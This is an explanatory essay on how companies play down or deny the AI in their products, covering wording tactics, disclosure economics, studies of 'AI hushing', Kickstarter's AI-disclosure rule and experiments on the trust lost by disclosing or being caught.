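# How companies understate the AI in their products, and what that does to oversight

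## What counts as understating the AI in a product?

In August 2025 YouTube acknowledged that it was altering some creators' short videos after upload, using what it called "traditional machine learning technology". Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). Samuel Woolley, who holds a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh, thought YouTube chose the term to obscure its use of AI, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025).

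A company understates the AI in a product when it leads an audience to believe that the product contains less AI, or less capable AI, than the company knows it does. It can do this by omission, vague wording or outright denial. The audience may be customers, staff, investors, reporters or a regulator, and a company can play down its AI to one of these while boasting about it to another. The opposite practice, labelling products "AI" when they contain little or none, is better known, and critics call it AI washing.

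Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines AI washing as exaggeration, the usual sense. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, use the term for both exaggeration and understatement, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone which one they mean.

### What a firm says and what it does

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla offer a useful way to sort the cases, by whether a firm uses AI and whether it says it does. They built a consumer experiment on the four possible combinations.

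| | The firm says it uses AI | The firm says it does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It uses AI** | Honest affirmation | Deceptive denial |
| **It does not use AI** | Deceptive boasting | Honest negation |

Deceptive denial, in which a company falsely says its product doesn't use AI, is the strongest form of understatement. It is believable only because some companies truthfully say that people do the work, and customers can't tell from the claim alone which companies are lying.

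The table has no cell for companies that don't mention their AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's written definition of deceptive denial includes "not stating" AI use, but the insurer in their experiment explicitly claims to use none. A company that says nothing hasn't lied, and what its audience believes depends on what they already assumed. It makes more sense to reserve "deceptive denial" for the false statement and to put omission and vague wording in the top row, somewhere between honest affirmation and denial.

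Omission leaves people with whatever they already thought, while vague wording also looks like an answer. A firm practises strategic vagueness when it chooses words with several possible meanings to avoid confirming or denying what its system does. *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (The Atlantic, 2025) notes that "image enhancement technology", a phrase from YouTube's first reply to a reporter, "could be anything".

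The table also treats AI as something a product either has or lacks, but a firm can disclose that its product uses AI and still understate how much the AI does. For example, a supplier misleads a hospital if it says its AI "helps radiologists prioritise" scans when the AI clears half of them without a radiologist looking at them.

### Five ways of doing it

A lender might feed every loan application to a model trained on past borrowers' repayment records. The model would produce a score, and a loan officer would click "approve" or "refuse", nearly always as the score suggests. The lender could describe this in at least five ways without mentioning AI.

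It can leave the AI out: "We answer every application within one working day." Readers learn about the service and nothing about the machinery.

A company can also call the AI by another technical name, as in "Our analytics rank applications by expected repayment." "Analytics" is accurate, and "algorithm" would be too, since every AI model runs on algorithms. But both words also cover a spreadsheet formula, and many readers will picture something closer to that.

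A third option is to deny using one particular kind of AI, as in "We do not use generative AI in lending." The statement is true but doesn't address whether the company uses other kinds of AI in lending. This is probably the most effective of the five options with a lay audience, because it sounds candid, and readers who don't know that generative AI is only one kind of AI will take it as a denial that the company uses any.

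The lender can also credit the decision to a human reviewer by saying "A loan officer makes every decision." This is accurate if the officer reads the file and often overrules the score, but an officer who spends four seconds on each case and follows the score 99 times in 100 is not making decisions in any sense an applicant would care about. Nobody outside the firm can tell which is happening without figures for time spent and scores overruled. Formal categories do not help much. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats an output as a recommendation if people go on to evaluate it, and as a decision only if it takes effect automatically, so even a four-second review keeps the model's output in the "recommendation" category.

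Finally, the lender can describe the system's purpose without describing its method, as in "Our system identifies borrowers who are likely to repay." The firm admits that a system exists, but the sentence would be just as true of a trained model, a points table from the 1970s or a clerk with a calculator.

The claim about the loan officer could be false, but the other four would pass a fact-check, which is a large part of their appeal.

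### Why the word "AI" leaves so much room

*What is AI?*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. The member countries did agree on a definition, which they revised in 2023. It roughly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. The system's objectives may be stated explicitly or be implicit in its data. Systems differ in how independently they act and in whether they keep changing after release.

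The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words, and legislators kept that wording when they amended the Act in 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. The definition matters commercially because it decides whether the Act can apply to a product. The European Commission splits it into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. For example, all software is machine-based, the autonomy element rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand, and adaptiveness is optional. Whether software qualifies depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". A system infers if it derives its own rules from data or reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, but not if it only carries out rules written by people.

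Machine learning systems derive their rules from data. The Commission's example is a spam filter. People label a large set of emails as "spam" or "not spam", and the system finds patterns that separate the two groups, without a programmer specifying what spam looks like. It then applies those patterns to new messages. The Commission therefore counts spam filters as AI, along with systems that spot fraud in card transactions or recognise cars in photographs.

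Generative AI is AI that produces new material, such as text, images, video or music. Today's generative systems are built with machine learning, which is itself a part of AI. A company that denies using generative AI therefore hasn't denied using machine learning or AI in general. The Atlantic points out that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition, and that a diffusion model, which learns to refine a very noisy image into a clear one, can either create a picture from nothing or sharpen an existing one. A company can largely decide for itself whether the sharpening counts as "generative".

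Official bodies also disagree at the other edge of the definition. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system whose good moves come from its ability to reason about how a game might go. The European Commission's guidelines exclude chess programs that use minimax, the standard method of searching ahead on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. Deep Blue was more or less a minimax program. The disagreement is odd because the two definitions share most of their words, and because the Commission's guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI a few pages earlier. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

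What counts as AI also changes over time, because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once they are used to it. The OECD gives the example of optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into editable text. The public no longer thinks of it as AI, although it runs on "textbook AI methods". Researchers have complained about this for decades, and the best-known version, that as soon as it works no one calls it AI any more, is usually attributed to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. Garson's *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* traces that attribution only to 2011, but finds the same idea in print by 1984 and 1985. Regulatory guidance now takes familiarity into account too. For the European Commission, many years of established use can be a sign that a system does only "basic data processing" and so is not AI. A company whose model is old enough may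 therefore have a reasonable argument that it has no AI to disclose.

Given the history of the term "artificial intelligence", it is unsurprising that people who adopted it because it appealed to one audience can drop it when it puts off another. Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from its first appearance, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, because McCarthy and three colleagues needed one name for a mix of problems and wanted to distance themselves from the rival field of cybernetics. Haigh, a historian of computing, treats AI as a brand that is unusually vague about which methods it covers.

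The terms that firms use instead of "AI" are just as ambiguous. Elsayed lists "machine learning", used with no technical detail, among the phrases that firms use to exaggerate, while Woolley objected to the same phrase as a way of hiding something. Both can be right, because the phrase makes a dull software company sound more advanced to an investor and makes a product sound less like AI to a musician worried about fake videos. So a list of suspect words isn't enough to identify understatement. One also has to know whom the firm was addressing and what it wanted from them.

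### When an understatement is strategic

Companies often have innocent reasons for not mentioning AI. A shop that licenses a stock-ordering system may not know how the software produces its forecasts, and the vendor may sincerely doubt that a twenty-year-old regression model counts as AI. An email provider that says it "filters spam" leaves out the AI, but readers don't assume that people do the filtering. A bank may decline to say which signals its fraud model uses because that information could help thieves avoid detection.

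An understatement is strategic when the firm knows about the AI, words its statement to benefit from the audience's ignorance, and addresses people who would act differently if they knew, for example by buying elsewhere, refusing to sign, going on strike or opening an inquiry. The shop doesn't qualify, because it didn't know about the AI. The spam filter doesn't qualify, because no customer would act differently if they knew about it. The bank doesn't qualify if its only reason for secrecy is to protect the model, but firms can use trade secrets and security as pretexts. A firm can usually keep a system's design secret while admitting that the system exists, so a firm that hides the system's existence should give a better reason than that the system is proprietary. There are exceptions, such as when knowing that a detector exists would help someone evade it.

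Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's definition also requires that the firm intend to promote its products or "stave off scrutiny or criticism". Researchers can write the facts into an experimental scenario, but the facts are harder to establish outside an experiment. Their real-world example is the health insurer UnitedHealth, which denied using AI in coverage decisions while owning a company known for predictive AI products. They say only that a gap between claim and reality is plausible.

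Motive is the difficult condition to establish, and the evidence for it varies in quality. The best evidence is an internal message telling staff to avoid the word "AI" and explaining why. Such documents mostly surface through lawsuits, leaks and former employees, so their absence proves little. A change of wording with no change in the product is nearly as good, particularly when it follows a backlash or a new law. A company's answer to a direct question can also be evidence. If a reporter asks whether a tool uses AI and the company replies that it does not use generative AI, the company probably chose that wording deliberately.

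Contradictory descriptions are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the imaginary lender tells investors about "AI-driven underwriting" in the same month that it tells applicants about its loan officers. This proves the lender knew it was using AI, but it is weaker evidence of why applicants weren't told, because firms often simplify for customers. Word choice alone is weaker still, and it was most of the evidence Woolley had about YouTube. Engineers routinely say "machine learning" to each other with nothing to hide. Showing that a firm stood to gain proves almost nothing, since nearly every firm would gain from something its customers don't know.

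### Developers and deployers

A firm's knowledge of an AI system often depends on whether it made the system. A developer builds or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. One company can be both. The AI Act's term for the developer is "provider", and its definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

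Suppose a hospital buys triage software that the vendor describes as a "clinical rules engine" but that is really a trained model. If the hospital then assures patients that no AI is involved, the vendor is responsible for the understatement, because the hospital is repeating in good faith what it was told. Now suppose the vendor advertises its AI prominently, but the hospital tells patients only that "our nurses assess every case". In this case the hospital is the one understating the AI. A hospital that suspects the truth and deliberately never asks is harder to classify. It can say that it didn't know, but that excuse gets weaker the more it did to avoid finding out.

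## When does a firm gain by staying silent about AI?

A hospital that avoids asking whether its triage software is AI presumably expects patients to dislike the answer. Economists have an old argument, known as unravelling, that this kind of silence should fail because people can guess the reason for it. Firms are likely to gain from staying silent about AI where that argument doesn't hold.

### Why silence should fail

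Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds from zero to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that the seller's words allow, the seller does best by stating the true number.

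The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose three kinds of translation agency are equally common. Human agencies use only human translators, mixed agencies have people edit machine drafts, and automated agencies deliver unedited machine output. If buyers knew which kind they were hiring, they would pay 100 for a human agency, 80 for a mixed one and 60 for an automated one, but they can't tell from the finished translation.

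If no agency says anything, buyers pay the average, 80. Human agencies can get 100 by disclosing, so they disclose. Buyers then know that any silent agency is mixed or automated, so they pay it only 70. Mixed agencies can get 80 by disclosing, so they disclose too. That leaves the automated agencies, and buyers pay them 60 whether or not they disclose.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when he is withholding something. Grossman also assumed that anyone could check a claim afterwards for free. That assumption holds for apples, but he noted that it fails for a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Claims about AI are often more like the doctor's,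 because a customer can't count the people who worked on a translation.

Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie. If unravelling works, so that buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent, a ban on lying is enough. Vague wording would then be harmless too, because a loan applicant who read "our analytics rank applications" would assume that a machine decides everything, but few people read company websites that way.

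### Where the argument breaks down

In practice, voluntary disclosure often doesn't spread to every firm, according to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), a study of how hidden information affects AI markets. For example, makers of healthier foods tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. AI developers, who can choose which test results to publish, will probably behave similarly, according to the study.

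The table shows what each kind of agency would earn per document under four different assumptions, after paying any cost of disclosure.

| | Human agency | Mixed agency | Automated agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Disclosure costs 12 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| Half of all agencies don't know what they use (earnings of those that know) | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| Buyers assume there is no AI unless told | 100 | 100 | 100 |

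The cost of proving a claim can keep some firms silent. Suppose an agency must pay an auditor 12 to certify its claim. Human agencies still disclose and keep 88. Mixed agencies would keep only 68, less than the 70 that buyers pay a silent agency, so they stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from automated agencies. Automated agencies then get 10 more than if disclosure were free, and mixed agencies get 10 less. This result depends on what buyers infer from silence. If they took it to mean raw machine output and paid only 60, mixed agencies would rather pay the auditor and keep 68.

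The general result comes from Verrecchia's 1983 work on discretionary disclosure. As Richardson (2001) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold that a firm's news must pass before the firm reveals it. That cost can include revealing strategy to rivals, as well as direct expenses such as an auditor's fee. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, gives the example of Microsoft, which showed rivals its strategy in 2021 by announcing that it was adding OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to its cloud service. Ju links the announcement to Google's decision to speed up its own work, but Google's reply, Bard, only arrived in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which was a more obvious reason for Google to hurry.

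**Doubt about what the seller knows.** In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't help a competitor. The explanation is that investors can't be sure whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news to disclose.

Translation agencies could easily be in this position if they send work to freelancers. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a small study of freelance work, 16 workers (39%) said they disclosed AI use only if the client asked, and another three (7%) avoided disclosing it at all. Many of the 16 waited because they thought AI was so common that raising it would be unnecessary or awkward, not because they were hiding anything.

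Suppose half the agencies of each kind don't know how their translations are made and can't prove that they don't know. Human and mixed agencies that do know will disclose. The silent group then consists of the agencies that don't know, whose work is worth 80 on average, and the automated agencies that do, whose work is worth 60. There are three times as many agencies that don't know, so the work of a silent agency is worth 75 on average. An automated agency that knows how its translations are made therefore gains 15 by posing as one that doesn't, even though disclosure is free.

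**Inattentive buyers.** If buyers assume that people do the work unless told otherwise, any agency that stays silent can charge 100. Human agencies already get full price, so they have no reason to disclose, and the unravelling never starts.

Real buyers are probably somewhere between this extreme and Grossman's perfect sceptics. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to share it. Those players shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of their partners weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Someone who applies for a loan every few years gets almost no feedback on how the decision was made. Customers may be even less sceptical than the players, who knew when their opponent was withholding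 something, because a customer may never have wondered whether a product uses AI.

### Telling investors one thing and customers another

Unravelling also depends on everyone agreeing on the worst case. A translation agency's customers may fear that machines do all the translating, while its investors may fear that it still employs too many translators, so no single interpretation of its silence is the worst for both groups.

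Suppose the agency is considering announcing that AI does most of its work. The claim would gain it 6 points with investors but lose it 4 with customers and 3 through added regulatory burden. Announcing it publicly would therefore leave the agency 1 point worse off, while telling only investors would leave it 6 points better off.

A firm can gain by telling only investors about its AI even when customers and the regulator will probably find out. If they find out with probability *p*, the claim to investors earns 6 − 7*p* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below 6/7. An extra loss of 5 for having hidden the AI would lower that limit to 1/2. A listed company's earnings calls are public, so it relies on customers not listening, as an airline might when it promotes AI pricing to shareholders and plays it down to passengers.

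This sum assumes that investors believe what they hear. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines when they should. "Cheap talk" means claims that nobody can verify and that the speaker loses nothing directly by making. In the model, a speaker knows which of two states is true, and each audience acts on what it believes. The speaker's gain from having an audience act on the truth instead of the falsehood depends on the audience and the state. If that gain is negative, the speaker would rather mislead the audience. An audience that hears the speaker in private can trust the speaker only if the gain is at least zero in both states. When both audiences listen together, the speaker has to tell them the same thing, so what matters is whether the gains from the two audiences add up to at least zero in each state.

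Suppose the agency's work is either mostly AI or mostly human. Telling investors the truth is worth +6 to the agency if the work is mostly AI and −5 if it is mostly human. With customers, the figures are −4 and +6. Neither audience should believe what it hears in private, because the agency would always tell investors that it uses AI and always tell customers that it doesn't. When it makes one public claim to both audiences, the totals are +2 and +1, so it does best by telling the truth in either case. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high rating from bond analysts and low wage demands from its union.

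If the agency admits to mostly AI, regulation reduces its payoff by 3. Its total for that state drops from +2 to −1, so the agency would rather claim that people do the work, and nobody has reason to trust its public statements any more. An extra listener can also spoil a conversation that would have been honest in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it. A software vendor might similarly be candid with a hospital's engineers but not in a brochure that patients will see.

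Some evidence suggests that people adjust to a second audience. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested a laboratory version of the game and found that adding a second listener changed how the speaker and the first listener communicated. Evidence also suggests that investors are more trusting than they should be under the model. Li's *AI Washing* (2025) found that American companies' share prices got a short-term boost around earnings announcements when managers talked more about AI, but not when the companies employed more AI staff. Over the next 180 trading days, investors turned against companies that had talked about AI without investing in it. A company that wants to impress investors without alarming customers can therefore expect at least a temporary reward.

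### When the risk is worth taking

A firm that stays silent about its AI is betting that nobody will expose it. Suppose an agency sells machine translation to buyers who assume human translation unless told otherwise. It can charge 100 if it stays silent and 60 if it discloses the AI. If a former employee goes to the press, the price falls to 40, which is 20 below the disclosure price because buyers resent the concealment as well as the AI. This 20 is the exposure penalty. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average price under silence is 100 − 60*p*, which is higher than the disclosure price as long as *p* is below two-thirds.

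The penalty is probably real, although the figure of 20 is invented. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) cites research in which exposure by a third party reduced trust more than admitting to AI use upfront.

A firm will accept a higher risk of exposure when its audience is more hostile to AI. If buyers minded AI less and would pay 90 for automated translation, the agency would be left with 70 after the same penalty for exposure. It would then gain from silence only if the chance of exposure were below one in three.

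A firm also gains more from silence when outsiders can't see its AI system, because exposure is less likely and people remain unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Players on Steam, an online games shop, compare developers' AI statements with what they can see in the game, but a credit applicant can't check a lender's model that way. Silence is less attractive when customers are long-standing, since they have more chances to notice something and more business to withdraw. Grossman left repeat customers out of his model to make conditions as favourable to silence as possible.

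Legal duties that apply only to AI also give firms a reason to stay silent. In the two-audience calculation, the public announcement would have earned the firm 2 without the regulatory cost, so the duty alone is enough to make it stay silent. In principle, the law applies to a system whatever the firm calls it, but a regulator that relies on firms to identify themselves will mostly hear from those that call their products AI. Penalties for deceiving customers or regulators encourage firms to disclose, but only if someone is likely to discover the deception.

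A platform doesn't always benefit from requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that can either detect and label AI-generated content itself or require creators to label it and penalize those it catches breaking the rule. The requirement is worthwhile only in a middle range, where AI content is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. When AI quality is low, the rule mostly discourages AI use and doesn't improve the content. When quality is high, audiences mark down good work because of its label, so the platform, like its creators, may prefer to avoid disclosure.

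### The environmental comparison

Companies hid good environmental news long before they hid AI. Kim and Lyon (2015), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, studied American electric utilities and found that some understated their environmental performance while others exaggerated it. They called the understatement brownwashing. One reason for it is that shareholders may regard environmental spending as money taken from them, particularly when profits are low. Greenhushing, a more recent word, means setting climate goals and keeping quiet about them. When the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed large companies in 2022, about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them.

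These cases resemble silence about AI because the same fact pleases one audience and annoys another. Hiding bad environmental news is a more ordinary kind of silence. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened, with a similar pattern for cybersecurity. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether their disclosures became more useful.

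The comparison between disclosing AI use and disclosing emissions is weakest on measurement. Outsiders can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns and check the company's account against the result. They have no similar way to check how much of a firm's work AI does, so researchers have had to use indirect measures.

### How common is understatement?

Most researchers use AI staff as a proxy for AI investment. Accountants who study company disclosures call understating that investment "AI hushing", and Ju has built a measure that can detect both hushing and its opposite, AI washing. Barrios and colleagues had earlier counted a company as an AI washer if it was in the top third for AI disclosure and the bottom third for AI staff, which put hushers and honest companies in the same group.

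Ju measures how much a company writes about AI when it describes past or current investments in the business section of its annual report, and what proportion of its employees list AI skills on LinkedIn. Ju ranks each company from 1 to 10 on both, relative to companies with similar products in the same year, and subtracts the staff rank from the disclosure rank. A company that ranks 9 for disclosure and 4 for staff scores +5, which suggests washing, while one that ranks 3 and 8 scores −5, which suggests hushing.

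When rivals pull ahead in technology, a company might exaggerate its AI to keep up appearances, or say less about it to avoid helping competitors. Ju tested this on 3,862 American companies from 2011 to 2023, measuring the pressure on each by comparing its rivals' accumulated research spending with its own. Companies under more pressure did more AI washing. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure raised the gap between the two ranks by 0.78, about 15% of the gap's standard deviation. These companies also hired more AI staff, but their talk about AI increased by more. The result held when Ju looked only at pressure caused by tax credits for rivals in other states, which makes it harder to argue that some hidden trait of the companies explains both the pressure and the talk.

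This is decent evidence that competition encourages exaggeration on average, but much weaker evidence of how many companies understate. The average score was −0.93 for annual reports and +0.54 for earnings calls, but these averages probably depend a lot on ties and on which companies are in the sample. In a ranking without ties, the average gap would be close to zero whatever companies did, because a company can only move up if another moves down. The averages therefore don't establish that companies are modest in formal filings and boastful when they speak, although *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes something like this among firms that keep their annual reports cautious while amplifying AI claims in promotional material.

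Ju's sample is also a problem because it includes only companies whose filings discuss past or current AI investment, which may exclude those that hide their AI completely. Li's study has a similar gap. It covers 721 American companies outside the technology industries from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which had discussed AI on an earnings call at least once. Among these companies, talking about AI did not predict hiring AI staff, even two years later. The study can help find companies that talk about AI without investing in it, but its data would not include a company that invested in AI and never discussed it on a call.

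Cao, Liu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. They found that the share of American public companies disclosing AI in their annual reports rose from 2.4% in 2010 to 20% in 2023, and that companies with more AI staff were significantly more likely to disclose it. Ju, who also studied annual reports, found almost no relationship between staffing and disclosure. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cao and colleagues measured whether a company disclosed AI at all, while Ju measured how much it wrote. Staffing may affect whether a company mentions AI but have little effect on how much it writes.

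Even the relationship that Cao and colleagues found is weak. Each additional percentage point of AI staff raised the chance of disclosure by only about 0.6 percentage points. Many companies with AI staff could therefore be staying silent about AI, though some of them must think their AI is too minor or too dull for an annual report.

Silence about AI in annual reports has become less common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI anywhere rose from 13% for 2020 to 51% for 2024. The share mentioning it in the section on risks rose from 4% to 43%, while the share mentioning it in the section describing the business rose more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their description of the business, and only 7% did the reverse.

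Some of the 26% may use AI but admit it only where the law makes them discuss their risks. Others may not use it at all. A bank can warn investors about AI-assisted fraud, or a retailer about competitors that use AI, without using any itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the companies in this group probably don't see AI as a core part of their operations, but a keyword count can't show which explanation is right.

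### Why a rank difference cannot show a motive

A company could score −5 on Ju's measure because it fears losing customers, wants to protect its methods from rivals, wants to avoid a regulator's attention, or employs AI specialists on a project that isn't worth mentioning. Some of its staff may also have exaggerated their skills on LinkedIn. Ju expects hushing mainly because companies want to keep secrets from rivals, but we can't tell from a negative score whether a company has that motive or fears public disapproval.

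The measure also relies on annual reports and earnings calls, which are the wrong sources for this purpose because they are mainly for investors, who tend to like AI. A company that described its AI accurately to investors and denied it to customers would score zero, the same as a company that was honest with everybody. A company that bought all its AI from a vendor and kept quiet about it would also score zero if it ranked equally low for AI staff and for how much it talked about AI. And if every company in an industry wrote half as much about AI as it should, the rankings wouldn't change.

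Evidence of a reputational motive would have to come from somewhere else, such as internal messages or a change of wording after a backlash.

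## What do buyers do when they learn that AI was used?

A company that discloses its use of AI may lose trust or sales (the disclosure penalty). A company that hides it also risks the exposure penalty if it is found out. Researchers have measured both penalties, mostly by asking people how they would react and only rarely by observing how they spend their own money.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

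The best field evidence comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards projects such as games, films and gadgets, most of which don't exist yet. On 29 August 2023 it began requiring creators to declare whether they had used AI to develop, design or promote a project. It published their answers on the project's page under the heading "Use of AI".

Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, treated the rule as a natural experiment and studied 35,832 projects that ended within a year before or after it. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much the funding of AI projects changed after the rule, then subtracted the change among other projects over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all projects alike, such as a bad year for crowdfunding.

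AI projects raised about 25% more than otherwise similar projects before the rule, and about 25% less afterwards. Their funding relative to those projects fell by an estimated 39.8%, from about 1.25 times as much to about 0.75 times. The number of backers fell by 23.9%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without Kickstarter's rule. They did so during the 12 months before the rule, even though ChatGPT came out in that period and might have turned backers against AI. But something other than the rule could have hurt AI projects after August 2023, such as growing opposition to AI art or a wave of careless projects.

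A bigger problem is how Wang and Liang identified AI projects. Creators didn't have to disclose AI use before the rule, so Wang and Liang flagged every project whose title or description contained at least one of 132 keywords, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". This search can flag a guidebook about ChatGPT that a person wrote unaided. It also misses creators who used an image generator for their artwork and never mentioned it, and this kind of undisclosed use matters most here.

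The search flagged about 5,300 projects over the two years, but only 1,220 had any AI disclosure. If the flagged projects were spread evenly over time, about 3,000 of them ended after the rule, and roughly 60% of those had no disclosure. The 39.8% fall is therefore an average across a group in which most projects had no disclosure. If the disclosures caused the whole fall, the fall among projects that had them must have been considerably larger.

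In their second test, Wang and Liang paired each project that disclosed AI with a similar one from before the disclosure rule. They did the same for projects that disclosed nothing, then compared the changes in funding and backers between the two groups. By this measure, projects that disclosed AI lost about 63% of their funding and 47% of their backers. However, pairing can't account for differences that the data didn't record. Projects that relied on AI may also have been worse in ways that backers noticed, so part of the 63% drop could be a response to poor work.

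Both tests gave results in the same direction, and the timing fits, so the rule probably cost AI projects money. The size of the loss is much less certain than a figure like 39.8% makes it seem.

### Does better wording help?

Wang and Liang also compared the disclosures with each other, using ratings from a language model. Projects in which AI produced most of the output raised about 55% less than those in which it played a minor part. Disclosures that were specific, or that sounded personal and frank, did better than vague or impersonal ones. Projects with an upbeat disclosure raised about 46% less than those with a plainer one. The wording may not be the cause, since a creator who can explain exactly what the AI did may also be better at planning a project.

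The researchers ran four small online experiments to isolate the effect of the wording. In each, participants read one of two versions of a real project's AI disclosure, then rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7.

| What the two versions varied | Average when high | Average when low |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work AI did | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| How specific the disclosure was | 4.8 | 3.2 |
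| How authentic it sounded | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| How upbeat it was | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In Wang and Liang's four experiments, the amount of AI used mattered more than the style of the disclosure. Participants who read about heavy AI use rated the creator's competence at 2.6 on average, compared with 5.8 for light use. A creator who has to disclose something therefore has a strong reason to understate the AI's role. The averages are rough, because only 266 people remained across all four experiments after Wang and Liang dropped 52 who had misjudged the version they read.

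Every participant in those experiments read a disclosure, so the results can't show whether any wording does as well as saying nothing. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in 13 experiments and found that participants trusted people and organisations that disclosed AI use less than those that didn't. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

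Schilke and Reimann (OBHDP, 2025) found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. These findings are compatible with the Kickstarter results, because a specific disclosure can do better than a vague one and still do worse than none.

Schilke and Reimann think people see AI use as less legitimate, or not quite a proper way to do the job. That is plausible for their scenarios, many of which involve services where people expect personal effort. A student, for example, may reasonably expect a professor to read the essay. The same people might not object to AI in a warehouse, and buyers who report less trust in a company may still buy from it.

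The comparison also shows how little participants penalized people for saying nothing. If they had assumed the worst of those people, as the unravelling argument requires, the penalty for disclosure would have been smaller.

### The cost of getting caught

Some of Schilke and Reimann's experiments also tested what happens when somebody else reveals the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Participants trusted AI users most when nobody disclosed the AI use, less when the users admitted it, and least when somebody else exposed it. Whether silence is worth the risk depends on how large these differences in trust are.

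In a similar comparison, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to imagine choosing a health insurer that says it uses AI, or one that says it doesn't. In the scenario, they fall ill a few months later and the insurer covers less of the cost than they expected. They then learn whether it used AI to calculate their cover. Participants rated their attitude to the company and, as a measure of purchase intention, their likelihood of renewing the policy, both from 1 to 7.

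| | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it used no AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Said it used no AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that hiding AI puts a firm's reputation at risk, and they emphasise the large gap between the insurer that lied about using AI and the one that truthfully denied it. An insurer that already uses AI can't truthfully deny it, so the relevant comparison is between admitting it (an attitude score of 2.49) and denying it and being found out (2.12). That difference of 0.37 is only about twice its standard error, and the difference of 0.09 for renewals could easily be chance.

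These averages allow a rough calculation, which does not appear in their paper, of when denial stops paying. If nobody discovers the AI, customers should feel much as they do about an insurer that truthfully uses none, so 3.39 can stand in for a successful lie. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average attitude under denial is 3.39 − 1.27*p*. Admitting the AI gives 2.49 for certain. The two are equal when

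*p* = (3.39 − 2.49) / (3.39 − 2.12) = 0.90 / 1.27 ≈ 0.71

Denial therefore produces a better average attitude unless the chance of exposure is above about 71%. For renewals, the threshold is about 92% (1.02 / 1.11), so an insurer that cared only about renewals would do better to lie even if it expected to be exposed nine times in ten.

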